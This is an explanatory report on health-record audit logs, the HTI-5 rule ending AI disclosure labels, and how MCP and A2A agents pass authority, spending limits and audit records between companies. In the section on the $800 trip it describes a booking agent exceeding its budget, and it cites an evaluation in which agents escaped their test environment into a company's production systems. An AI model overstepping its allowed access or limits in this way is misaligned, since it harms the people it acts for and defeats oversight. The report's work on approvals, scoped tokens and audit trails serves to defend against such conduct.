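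A related resource, Provenance, describes where data came from. When a hospital imports a drug list from a clinic, Provenance can identify the doctor who wrote the list, the organisation the doctor was acting for and the document that contained it. It can also include a digital signature. The program that creates or changes the data normally writes the Provenance, which can then travel with the data to the next hospital. AuditEvents usually stay in the system that recorded them. They also cover actions that change nothing, so the nurse looking at a record out of curiosity would produce an AuditEvent but no Provenance.

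American rules require little of FHIR's Provenance and AuditEvent resources. A certified FHIR interface must be able to show which organisation a piece of data came from and when it was written. The audit criteria specify what a log contains but don't require the AuditEvent format. An investigator following one patient's data through three hospitals may therefore have to reconcile three different log formats by hand.

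### How far investigators can rely on the logs

Some early systems had large gaps in their audit logs. In *Modifying Without a Trace* (2012), King, Smith and Williams examined three open-source record systems and found that they logged, on average, 12.5% of the 16 types of event the researchers checked for. The researchers also ran 58 narrower tests on each system, and only 4% of the tests passed. A user could change a patient's personal details without leaving a record of who did it. King and colleagues suspected that general guidelines contributed to the gaps, because developers could interpret a broad category of event in many ways. The study covered no commercial products, and the certification criteria have since become more specific.

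Some hospitals could also interfere with their own logs. *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (OIG, 2013) surveyed hospitals that had received federal incentive payments. Nearly all had the recommended audit functions, but nearly half said they could delete the logs. Certification may not have guaranteed accurate logs either. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks's certified software failed to record users' actions accurately.

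A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. At Memorial Healthcare System in Florida, someone used the still-active login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patients' records every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting about 80,000 people. Memorial had failed to review its activity records regularly, although it had identified the danger in its own risk analyses. In 2017 it paid the health department $5.5 million to settle the case.

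Investigators can use a log to establish that an account opened a record at a certain time, or that somebody edited a note after the patient died. They can't easily tell who was at the keyboard, and the log rarely records why they did it. It can also be hard to tell what a user was doing, since a doctor who has a chart open for nine minutes may be reading it or talking to the patient. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020) reviewed 85 studies that used audit logs to work out how clinicians spend their time, and found that only a minority had checked their measures against another source.

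### The 31 source attributes

ONC introduced a different kind of record for AI tools in a rule that took effect in February 2024 (ONC, 2024). The new duties started on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). On the same day, the criterion that contained them became part of the "Base EHR" definition, a set of core functions that a hospital's record system needs for Medicare's programme, so vendors who sold complete record systems to hospitals could hardly avoid the criterion.

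The duties covered "predictive decision support interventions", meaning software that supports decisions using relationships learned from training data, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. HIMSS notes that the definition applied regardless of a tool's purpose or risk, so a vendor couldn't avoid the duties by calling a tool low-risk.

For each tool they offered, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes", often compared to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

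- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Suppose a children's hospital is considering a sepsis alert. According to the label, the alert was trained on data from adults at four city hospitals, and nobody has tested it on children. A doctor who sees the alert at three in the morning is unlikely to open the label and may not have time to act on it. The hospital's purchasing committee could read the label months earlier and refuse to buy the tool, or ask for a trial on the hospital's own patients first.

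Developers also had to analyse the risks of these tools, such as those to validity, fairness, safety and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and have policies for governing the data. They had to keep both their risk practices and the source attributes up to date. However, the label was the vendor's own account of the tool, and a hospital that wanted to know whether the alert worked on its wards still had to measure that itself.

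ONC intended the labels for more than one kind of reader. AHIMA, the association for health records managers, says in *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024) that developers had to display the attributes directly to end users, and that the attributes also help organisations judge whether a tool is "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe". ONC and its critics later disagreed about which of these readers mattered.

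### What ONC proposed and what it kept

In December 2025 ONC proposed HTI-5, the fifth rule in its "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability" series, to carry out President Trump's order to reduce what companies spend on complying with federal regulation. ONC said it planned to "aggressively reduce and remove" older criteria that weren't based on FHIR, and to rebuild the programme around FHIR interfaces.

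ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 of the programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision. The 34 include all 13 privacy and security criteria, which cover audit logs, encryption, multi-factor authentication and automatic logout, among other things. They also include safety-enhanced design, which requires the usability tests that vendors had carried out so unevenly, and quality management, which concerns how a developer controls the quality of its software.

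The final rule was much narrower. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. The table compares the two versions for the criteria that matter most to oversight.

| Criterion | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable events and tamper-resistance | Remove when the rule takes effect | Kept |
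| Audit reports | Remove when the rule takes effect | Kept |
| Auditing actions on health information | Remove when the rule takes effect | Kept |
| Safety-enhanced design | Remove when the rule takes effect | Kept |
| Quality management system | Remove when the rule takes effect | Kept |
| Decision support interventions | Revise when the rule takes effect | AI disclosure and risk-management duties end on 28 December 2026 |

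The sources for the "kept" entries describe the surviving requirements by group. Pennic says ONC preserved the basic privacy and security requirements and held its position on usability and quality management. Gayed (2026) says in an investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, that every privacy and security requirement survived, which would include all three audit criteria. Those 13 privacy and security criteria account for most of the difference of 20 between the proposal and the final rule.

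Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office, says three of the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The criteria that ONC kept remain in effect.

Drummond Group, which certifies record systems, pointed out in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that removing a criterion wouldn't remove the need for the function, because other laws, contracts or customers might still require it. That was reasonable in the case of audit logs, given HIPAA, but OIG's survey suggests that having an audit function doesn't ensure the log is safe from deletion.

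The vendors didn't want every cut either. The EHR Association (2026), which represents them, welcomed the final rule partly because ONC had not gone ahead with some proposals that the association had questioned, though it didn't say which ones in its statement. A vendor might prefer to keep a security criterion because the vendor can then show one certificate to hundreds of customers who would otherwise each ask the same question.

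### The dispute over who read the labels

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave several reasons for ending the AI duties. It said that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients and that compliance discouraged developers from investing. It also thought that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

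A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some said the real readers were the hospital staff who govern, buy and check the safety of software. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but removed the requirement.

Both sides may be right about the facts, since clinicians could have ignored the labels while purchasing committees relied on them. A committee might open a label once, before buying a tool that will affect thousands of patients, so the number of times clinicians opened it is a poor measure of its value. The commenters also leave a gap, because they explain who should read the labels but don't establish how many committees did, or whether any rejected a dangerous tool as a result. The duties will end after just under two years, which gave researchers little time to find out.

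The cost argument is hard to assess for the labels alone because the government's savings estimates combine the AI duties with many other requirements. HHS estimates that the final rule as a whole will save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) put the savings from the larger proposal at 1.4 million hours in the first year, or 4,000 hours per developer, which implies about 350 developers. If that number still holds, the final rule will save the average developer roughly $300,000 a year.

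The overlap with other law is partial. Many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and Nonalgorithmic says that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for those. That rule makes hospitals responsible for avoiding discrimination through the tools they use, but it doesn't require a vendor to disclose how accurate a sepsis alert is. A hospital trying to comply may need some of the information that was on the label, such as which patient characteristics the tool uses.

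Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital probably can't. The small hospital would still benefit if the vendor gave every customer the same document. The end of the labels is therefore a fair test of whether buyers will maintain a disclosure standard that the law no longer requires, but results can't be available before 2027.

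Evidence from another AI programme supports keeping records of what tools actually do. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in six states, uses AI vendors to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Within three months, its administrators had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't, or 58%. Some of these requests may not have been AI errors, since the AI may have been meant to pass doubtful cases to a person. No label written before the pilot could have supplied these figures, which became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

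### The postponed rule on AI access

ONC also put off its proposed changes to the information blocking rules. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as a significant retreat from the overhaul ONC first planned.

One of the postponed changes would have directly affected AI agents. According to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, ONC wanted the definitions of "access" and "use" to cover automated means, including "autonomous AI systems". Suppose a patient asks an AI agent to collect her records from five hospitals, and one hospital's vendor blocks all automated requests. Under the proposed wording, she could have argued more easily that the vendor was interfering with access to her data. The vendor could still have relied on an exception, though ONC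 also wanted to narrow some exceptions.

The existing definitions remain in force, so the postponement doesn't make it lawful to block every AI agent, but it leaves the law on blocking them less clear. The EHR Association, which had raised concerns about the changes, welcomed the extra time for discussion.

### What the mention of MCP requires

In the preamble to HTI-5, which explains the agency's reasoning, ONC writes that removing older criteria will let developers create AI products "that combine FHIR with newer standards", and gives MCP as the example. The sentence is almost unchanged from the proposed rule, except that "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence".

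The sentence is in the preamble, so it imposes no duties. A preamble can help a court interpret a rule, but the duties are in the regulation itself, and ONC has not incorporated MCP there as it did FHIR. Developers don't need to support MCP to get a certificate, and supporting it doesn't count towards one.

In that passage, ONC presents MCP as a way to give AI models information. It does not find that MCP is safe, or say who may authorise an agent or what records the agent must leave. A vendor could put an MCP server in front of its certified FHIR interface today. The laboratory's FHIR tests would cover the interface but not the server, where a flaw in authorisation might let an agent see the wrong patient's data.

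The 31 attributes might not have helped with such an agent, because they applied to tools that came with certified software and not to outside tools that a patient or hospital connected. The audit criteria are more useful here, because if an agent reads a test result through MCP, the record system behind it should still log the request. The entry will show the account that the agent used, which may belong to the agent, to a doctor or to software that dozens of agents share.

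## What does one AI agent pass to another under current protocols?

Under MCP and A2A, an agent passes on a request, some identifiers and usually a credential that shows who is calling. Neither protocol has a standard field for a spending limit. If the limit is just a sentence in the request, it holds only as long as each agent understands it, obeys it and repeats it to the next. Signed tokens and payment mandates can carry a limit that other software can check, but neither protocol requires them.

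### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

MCP links a client in the AI application to a server, which offers tools that the application's model can call, such as a flight search. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. In September, *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described it as the latest.

A call to a travel search tool might look roughly like this, following the sample in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026):

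```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_trips

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_trips",
    "arguments": { "from": "Denver", "to": "Boston", "max_total": 800 },
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
               { "name": "booking-agent", "version": "1.0" } } } }
```

The tool's name is in a header as well as in the body, so a company's gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the body. This tool accepts a maximum price only because its maker chose to include that option. The "clientInfo" entry identifies the program making the call, not the person it works for.

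Earlier versions of the protocol kept a session open between client and server. Now each request is independent, and a server that needs to keep information between calls can give the model a reference to send back with the next one. A budget covering several purchases could therefore depend on the model returning the right reference.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers that use it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a version of OAuth, the token-based method that FHIR apps use. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other. This stops a flight-search server from reusing a customer's token at her bank. If the token doesn't cover an action, the server should reply with the permissions, or "scopes", that the action needs. The client should then request those along with the ones it already had,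 so its authority tends to grow during a job.

A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user something. It returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets the server send a form or a link to a web page. The user can accept, decline or close the request without choosing, and the client must make declining easy. Servers must not collect passwords or payment credentials through the form, because the client would see them.

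In the release announcement, the database host Supabase says its tools could use the feature to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. But MCP does not require servers to ask for confirmation.

### How A2A hands over a task

The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as a standard for four objects:

- **Agent Card:** the agent's public profile, which also lists the ways to sign in
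- **Task:** a unit of work with an ID, a current state and sometimes a history
- **Message:** one communication between the agents, made up of text, files or structured data
- **Artifact:** something the task produces, such as an itinerary

The other agent's workings stay private, so the sender sees only the card, the messages, the artifacts and the task's states. A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the agent needs more information or authorisation.

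A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and a minor update followed in May. The specification requires every agent to make a card available, but the card doesn't have to be signed or name the organisation behind the agent. A signature lets a client check that the card came from the claimed provider and that nobody has altered it.

### An $800 trip that costs $1,150

Dana, a sales manager, asks her company's assistant agent to book a trip to a trade fair in Boston and allows it to spend up to $800. The assistant hands the booking to a travel firm's booking agent. The travel firm is allowed to charge bookings to a card the company keeps on file with a payment firm, so the booking agent hands the payment to the payment firm's agent, which charges $1,150.

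The assistant begins by fetching the booking agent's card from a standard address on the travel firm's website. The card lists a trip-booking skill and says that the agent accepts OAuth tokens. The assistant gets a token from the travel firm's authorisation server, puts it in the header of its request and sends this message:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Book Dana a return flight from Denver to
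       Boston, 12 to 14 January, and two nights in a hotel.
       Spend no more than $800 in total." } ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

The role is "user" even though an agent wrote the message, because A2A uses that value for whoever sends the request. The assistant uses the last line to request an immediate reply. Without it, the booking agent would reply only when it had finished or needed something. The assistant can then check on the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address for notifications.

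The booking agent searches for trips under $800 through an MCP tool and finds none, because the fair has pushed up hotel prices. It searches again without the maximum and chooses a flight for $430 and a hotel for $720. It then sends the payment agent a new message:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-2",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Charge $1,150 to the company's card
       for booking 7731." } ]
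  }
}
```

The table follows the limit through the whole exchange.

| Step | What one agent sends the other | Where the $800 limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant finds booking agent | The booking agent's card | Not there yet |
| Assistant to booking agent | The trip request and a token for the travel firm | In one sentence of text |
| Booking agent to assistant | A task ID and the state "working" | Not repeated |
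| Booking agent to payment agent | The instruction to charge $1,150 and a token for the payment firm | Lost |
| Payment agent to booking agent | The state "completed" and a receipt for $1,150 | Lost |
| Booking agent to assistant | The state "completed", an itinerary and the price | Only in the original request |

Every message in this exchange is valid, but the payment agent cannot detect the limit. The payment task also has its own ID, and the field that would link that task to the trip is optional, so the booking agent can leave it empty.

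The booking agent knew the limit and could have rejected the task or asked for more money. Better wording might have helped, but agents can exceed their limits in pursuit of a goal. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had to solve a security benchmark. They broke out of their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help them solve it. Overspending on a hotel is much less serious, but in both cases the agent had a legitimate goal and more access than it needed.

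### Pausing to ask for approval

A2A lets agents pass a request for approval back along the chain. Suppose the payment firm requires a person's consent for any charge over $1,000. Its agent changes the state of its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. The booking agent can try to settle the matter itself or put its own task into the same state. If it pauses its task, the assistant can see that and ask Dana. She would then see both the trip she asked for and the $1,150 charge, and could say no.

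That works only if an agent pauses to ask for approval. A2A doesn't specify which actions need approval, so the payment agent paused only because of its own $1,000 rule. Even then, the booking agent could approve the charge itself instead of passing the question on.

The working draft of the next A2A specification also explicitly leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the credential issuer or an extension. It warns agents not to assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task. If Dana approves $1,150 for this booking, whether a later baggage fee needs another approval depends on how the system is configured.

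AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, already offers one way to enforce approvals. An administrator can mark a tool as "Needs Approval", and a call to it then triggers a notification on a registered device. According to AGNTCY, the notification shows the caller, the receiver and the tool. Dana would also need to see the amount, because the same tool would be used to charge either $80 or $1,150.

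### What the specifications require

Both specifications use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options.

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| **A2A** | |
| Encrypt traffic between agents in production | Required |
| Authenticate each request | Required, using the methods the receiving agent has declared |
| Check that the caller may make the request | Required, but each agent sets its own rules |
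| Verify a card's signature before trusting the card | Recommended |
| Pause for approval before an expensive action | Left to the implementer |
| Name the requested operation or its spending limit in a standard field | No such field |
| **MCP** | |
| Use authorisation | Optional |
| Reject tokens meant for another server | Required where the server uses authorisation |
| Ask for only the permissions needed | Recommended |
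| Ask the user before an expensive action | Left to the implementer |

The requirements mostly concern the caller's identity and its permission to use the service. In the Boston case, all three agents could meet every requirement and still overspend. The travel firm was a real customer of the payment firm and had permission to charge the card.

A2A requests are harder to check than MCP requests because they have no field that names the operation. An MCP gateway can read the tool name `charge_card` and apply a rule to it, but an A2A gateway has to infer from the message text that the request is for a payment. An Agent Card can list the permissions that each skill needs, but the request doesn't have to identify the skill.

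### Writing the limit as data

Developers can add fields to A2A through extensions. An extension has a web address as its name, and its data go in a message's metadata. The assistant could add something like this to its request:

```
"metadata": {
  "https://example.com/spending-limit/v1":
    { "maxTotal": 800, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

Software can check this more easily than a sentence, but the booking agent may not support the extension. A2A recommends that an agent ignore an extension it doesn't support and carry on, unless the agent's own card marks the extension as required. The travel firm writes that card, so Dana's company can't make its spending limit compulsory by adding it to a message. The assistant would have to read the card first and use a different booking agent if the card didn't list the extension.

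AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the task to involve. The receiving agent would check the declaration against its own rules, and then against the work it is about to do. A declaration could only reduce what the sender was already allowed to ask for, so an agent couldn't give itself new powers by declaring them. Nobody has registered this extension yet. In May 2026, A2A's developers began a separate one, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which they label experimental.

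Even with a supported extension, the booking agent must copy the limit into its message to the payment agent. If it omits the field, the payment agent again receives only a request for $1,150.

### Tokens that record who is acting

An ordinary access token shows that its holder may use a service. The booking agent's token for the payment firm might have the scope `payments:charge`, which allows a $1,150 charge as well as an $80 one. The token also contains no information about Dana if the payment firm issued it to the travel firm. Anyone who obtains a token like this can usually use it, unless the issuer ties it to a secret key that the agent must prove it has.

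OAuth token exchange, a published internet standard, can preserve the link to Dana. An agent takes the token it holds to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can identify both the person who gave the authority and the agent now using it. AGNTCY gives an illustrative token for restarting a computer service. Adapted to the trip, with a spending limit added, the part that matters would look like this:

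```
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "company-assistant" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "trip-5c2a" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "travel_payment", "actions": ["charge"],
      "maxTotal": 800, "currency": "USD" }
  ]
}
```

The first line identifies Dana. "Act" is short for "actor". The outer entry identifies the booking agent, which is presenting the token, and the inner entry identifies the assistant that gave it the task. The issuer signs the whole token, so the booking agent can't change 800 to 1,150 without invalidating the signature.

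The record of actors alone wouldn't have prevented the overcharge. The payment firm would know that the booking agent was acting for Dana, but it would need the last part of the token to know how much she allowed. It would also have to trust the issuer, understand the `travel_payment` type and refuse charges above the maximum. AGNTCY does not yet issue tokens bound to a task in this way, and neither A2A nor MCP requires them.

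### Limits that can only shrink

Darapaneni and colleagues used assumed error rates to model the rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. This rule is easy to apply to a number, such as a spending limit. The assistant has an $800 limit and can give the booking agent any limit up to that amount. When the booking agent requests a token for the payment firm, the authorisation server compares the requested limit with the existing one and refuses anything higher.

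Checking each token separately is not enough, though. The flight costs $430 and the hotel $720, so if the booking agent asks for two payments, each with its own $800 token, both pass and the company pays $1,150. Somebody has to keep a running total, which would show $370 remaining after the flight, so the request for $720 should fail. With two payment firms, neither could see the other's charge, so the company or one authorisation server would have to keep the total for both.

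Other limits are harder to compare. A computer can check whether $370 is less than $800, but not whether "somewhere near the trade fair" is narrower than "a sensible hotel". AGNTCY similarly says that the goal a person delegates helps whoever must approve an action, but that a server can't test a call against the goal because it is free text.

### What the IETF drafts would add

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for token exchange. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Some drafts come from an official working group, but an individual draft represents only its authors' views.

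*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes routing requests between agents in different organisations through a gateway. In the Boston case, the assistant would send the gateway its token and a statement of what it wants. The gateway would exchange the token for a narrower one that the travel firm accepts. The gateway and the travel firm would both check that the credentials had not been revoked, and a separate service would record the exchange.

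Under the draft framework, credentials must identify both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent must prove that it holds the matching private key. Credentials should last hours or days instead of months. The draft uses "MUST" often, but it is an individual, informational draft, and the March version expired on 16 September 2026.

A more detailed proposal, AAP, was submitted to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in July (IETF, 2026). It would add separate tokens for an agent's identity, for a short-lived permission and for passing that permission to another agent. If a permission were withdrawn, AAP would also notify other organisations within a fixed time. AAP is meant to work alongside A2A and MCP, but as a draft it could change or lapse.

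Two drafts from the IETF's OAuth working group go further. One, on client metadata, lets an agent identify itself with a web address that its owner controls, so Dana's company wouldn't have to register its assistant separately with every travel firm. MCP already recommends this method and has deprecated the automatic registration it used before. The other draft defines "transaction tokens", which carry details of a request through a chain of services, but only inside one trust domain, such as a single company, so they wouldn't cover the whole Boston trip, which involves three.

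### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) directly addresses the kind of limit Dana set, using signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the buyer is purchasing, and a payment mandate covers how much to pay and with which card or account.

If Dana is present, she sees the final purchase and approves it herself. Otherwise, she approves an "open" mandate containing her conditions in advance. Under AP2, the conditions for a payment can include a budget and the permitted means of payment. Eco, a payments company, adds that an open checkout mandate can limit the sellers and the items. The shopping agent later prepares a "closed" mandate for one exact purchase and amount. It presents the closed payment mandate to the credential provider, the service that supplies the means of payment, and receives a payment credential only if the mandate passes verification.

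Under AP2, the assistant in the Boston chain could act as the shopping agent and the travel firm as the seller. The booking agent would return a final price of $1,150, and the assistant would have to turn Dana's open mandate, which has an $800 budget, into a closed mandate for $1,150. A credential provider that compared the two mandates would refuse the payment. The booking agent could no longer lose the limit by leaving it out of a message, because it would not request the payment.

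Keeping the budget in the payment mandate also has a commercial advantage, because the seller doesn't see it. AP2 shares the payment mandate with the credential provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor, while the seller gets the checkout mandate. In the original exchange, by contrast, the assistant told the travel firm how much Dana was willing to spend.

A mandate covers only the conditions written into it. If Dana had set only a budget, a $790 non-refundable trip in the wrong week would pass. AP2 requires the payment processor to return a signed receipt after accepting or rejecting a payment, but the receipt wouldn't get Dana's money back.

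The seller and the agent's platform also have to support mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which connects shopping agents with businesses, offers AP2 as an extension. A draft of the extension requires the platform to produce both kinds of mandate and requires the platform's signature to cover the terms the business has signed. But under UCP, the extension is active only if both sides list it among their capabilities. If the travel firm hasn't added it, Dana's company has to find another seller or go back to asking the booking agent to stay under $800.

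## What must a handoff record contain to show who is responsible?

To find out who caused Dana's $1,150 charge, an investigator would have to follow her $800 limit from one company to the next and see where it disappeared. The investigator would need a record of every handoff, including the limits and exact instructions, with copies kept by more than one company. Neither MCP nor A2A requires such a record. Even with a complete record of what happened, someone would still have to decide who pays.

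### What an investigator needs

Suppose Dana's company disputes the charge. The payment firm can show that the travel firm's agent had a valid token and asked for $1,150, and the travel firm can show that it booked a real flight and hotel. But neither firm's ordinary logs have to record a limit. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes a similar dispute in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user can't tell whether the mistake lies with their own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

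An oversight record that could settle such a dispute needs roughly these fields:

| Field | In the Boston trip |
|---|---|
| Person or firm the agents act for | Dana and her company |
| Each agent and its operator | The assistant (Dana's company), the booking agent (travel firm), the payment agent (payment firm) |
| Authority and its limits | Book a trip for up to $800 |
| Instructions and context | The exact text of each request |
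| Approvals | Dana approved $800, and nobody approved $1,150 |
| Action, with its details | A charge of $1,150 to the company's card |
| Outcome | The charge went through |
| Time | When each request left and arrived |
| Link to the previous step | The payment request points back to the trip request |

An IETF working group adopted a less demanding list in September, in a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The March version (IETF, 2026) requires logs to include the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision on it, the time and an identifier that links related events. It also covers risk signals and withdrawn permissions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A payment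 firm could therefore log that it allowed a charge for Dana, leave out the amount, and still comply. Another IETF draft proposes adding a signed record of the decision to allow an action, which the list lacks.

Other proposals require more information. *SARC* (2026) would record which agent chose an action, which one carried it out, and which rules the system checked. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls for a record of which agent produced each part of a combined result, which would matter if separate agents had picked Dana's flight and hotel. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires that a reviewer be able to check whether each access was authorised when it happened. Otherwise, if Dana had raised her limit at noon, nobody could tell whether a charge that morning had been allowed.

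A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can test mechanically. For example, if no log includes Dana's limit, nobody can tell from the logs whether $1,150 exceeded it.

Many organisations cannot always link an agent's actions to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The other 72% may include companies that can do this in most of their systems, so the survey does not support the paper's suggestion that accountability may be missing in about three quarters of deployments.

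The IETF has no agreed format for these records. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to hold a session on the subject, but it declined in July. Kühlewind's draft with Birkholz, updated in September, is still an individual proposal.

### A record of the Boston trip

Kühlewind and Birkholz want each participant to record its own part of a job. A shared identifier would connect the entries, and each entry would point to the one before it. Their draft has separate formats for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in authority. This simplified record uses one format for all three steps:

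```
{ "job": "trip-5c2a", "id": "r1", "previous": null,
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:00:04Z",
  "acting_for": "dana@company.example",
  "from": "company-assistant (Dana's company)",
  "to": "booking-agent (travel firm)",
  "authority": { "action": "book_trip", "max_total": 800 },
  "message": "Book Dana a return flight from Denver to Boston ...
              Spend no more than $800 in total.",
  "approval": "dana, 08:58",
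  "outcome": "accepted" }

{ "job": "trip-5c2a", "id": "r2", "previous": "r1",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:06:40Z",
  "acting_for": "dana@company.example",
  "from": "booking-agent (travel firm)",
  "to": "payment-agent (payment firm)",
  "authority": { "action": "charge_card", "max_total": null },
  "message": "Charge $1,150 to the company's card for booking 7731.",
  "approval": null,
  "outcome": "accepted" }

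{ "job": "trip-5c2a", "id": "r3", "previous": "r2",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:06:43Z",
  "acting_for": "dana@company.example",
  "from": "payment-agent (payment firm)",
  "to": "card network",
  "action": { "type": "charge", "amount": 1150 },
  "approval": null,
  "outcome": "completed" }
```

The investigator starts with the charge in r3 and works backwards. The $800 limit is in r1 but not in r2, so the booking agent dropped it. The value "null" in r2 means the request had no limit. If the field were missing, the investigator could not tell whether the request had no limit or the software did not support limits. Blank drug doses caused the same ambiguity in hospital documents.

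The sender and the receiver should each keep their own copy of r1 and r2. Comparing the copies lets the investigator distinguish several failures that all end in the same $1,150 charge:

| What went wrong | Company's copy of the trip request | Travel firm's copy | Payment firm's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never sent the limit | No limit | No limit | No limit received, $1,150 charged |
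| The booking agent ignored the limit | $800 | $800 | No limit received, $1,150 charged |
| The payment agent ignored the limit | $800 | $800 | $800 limit received, $1,150 charged |
| One company's copy is false | $800 | No limit | No limit received, $1,150 charged |

In the last case, the mismatch shows that at least one copy is wrong, but not which one. A receipt would help if the travel firm had signed it when the request arrived and it contained a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the request's exact text. The investigator could hash the company's copy and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If they matched, the travel firm had received the sentence about $800, and its copy was wrong.

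The "approval" field also needs evidence from outside the agent. Zhao imagines a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The firm's policy requires one, so Zhao counts the claim as false. For another, the server's log for that hour is lost, and Zhao calls the result undecidable because a missing record doesn't prove there was no approval. The IETF draft likewise says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The entry "dana, 08:58" is therefore only the assistant's account until another system confirms it.

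### Cause and legal liability

In the sample record, the booking agent caused the overcharge. Whether the travel firm owes a refund depends on what it agreed with Dana's company, which the record may not show. Their contract might allow the firm to book at the best available price, or make a budget binding only if the company enters it on a certain form. The company might also have agreed to pay every charge the firm makes to its card.

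The record can still supply facts for the legal argument, such as proof that the travel firm knew about the limit seven minutes before it asked for the payment. But Zhao stresses that finding a breach of a stated policy doesn't by itself decide liability. None of the logs can show what a person understood when they clicked "approve", either.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes calculating each agent's share of responsibility from how much of the decision it received and passed on. Suppose the assistant gives the booking agent 90% of the decision, and the booking agent passes on 20% of that to the payment agent. The booking agent's share is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the payment agent's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. *SBD* says the shares always add up to 100%, but here they total 90% because the formula leaves out the 10% that the assistant kept.

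That is easy to fix by adding the assistant's share. A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't account for what each agent did. The booking agent would get 72% of the responsibility whether it ignored the limit or never received it, a difference that a court would probably consider crucial.

### What traces, hashes and receipts prove

Engineers have several ways to connect the entries in a record and protect them from later changes. Each one proves something fairly narrow.

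| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | Which entries belong to the same job | Whether the entries are true |
| OpenTelemetry trace | The order and timing of the steps that programs reported | Who authorised them, unless developers add that |
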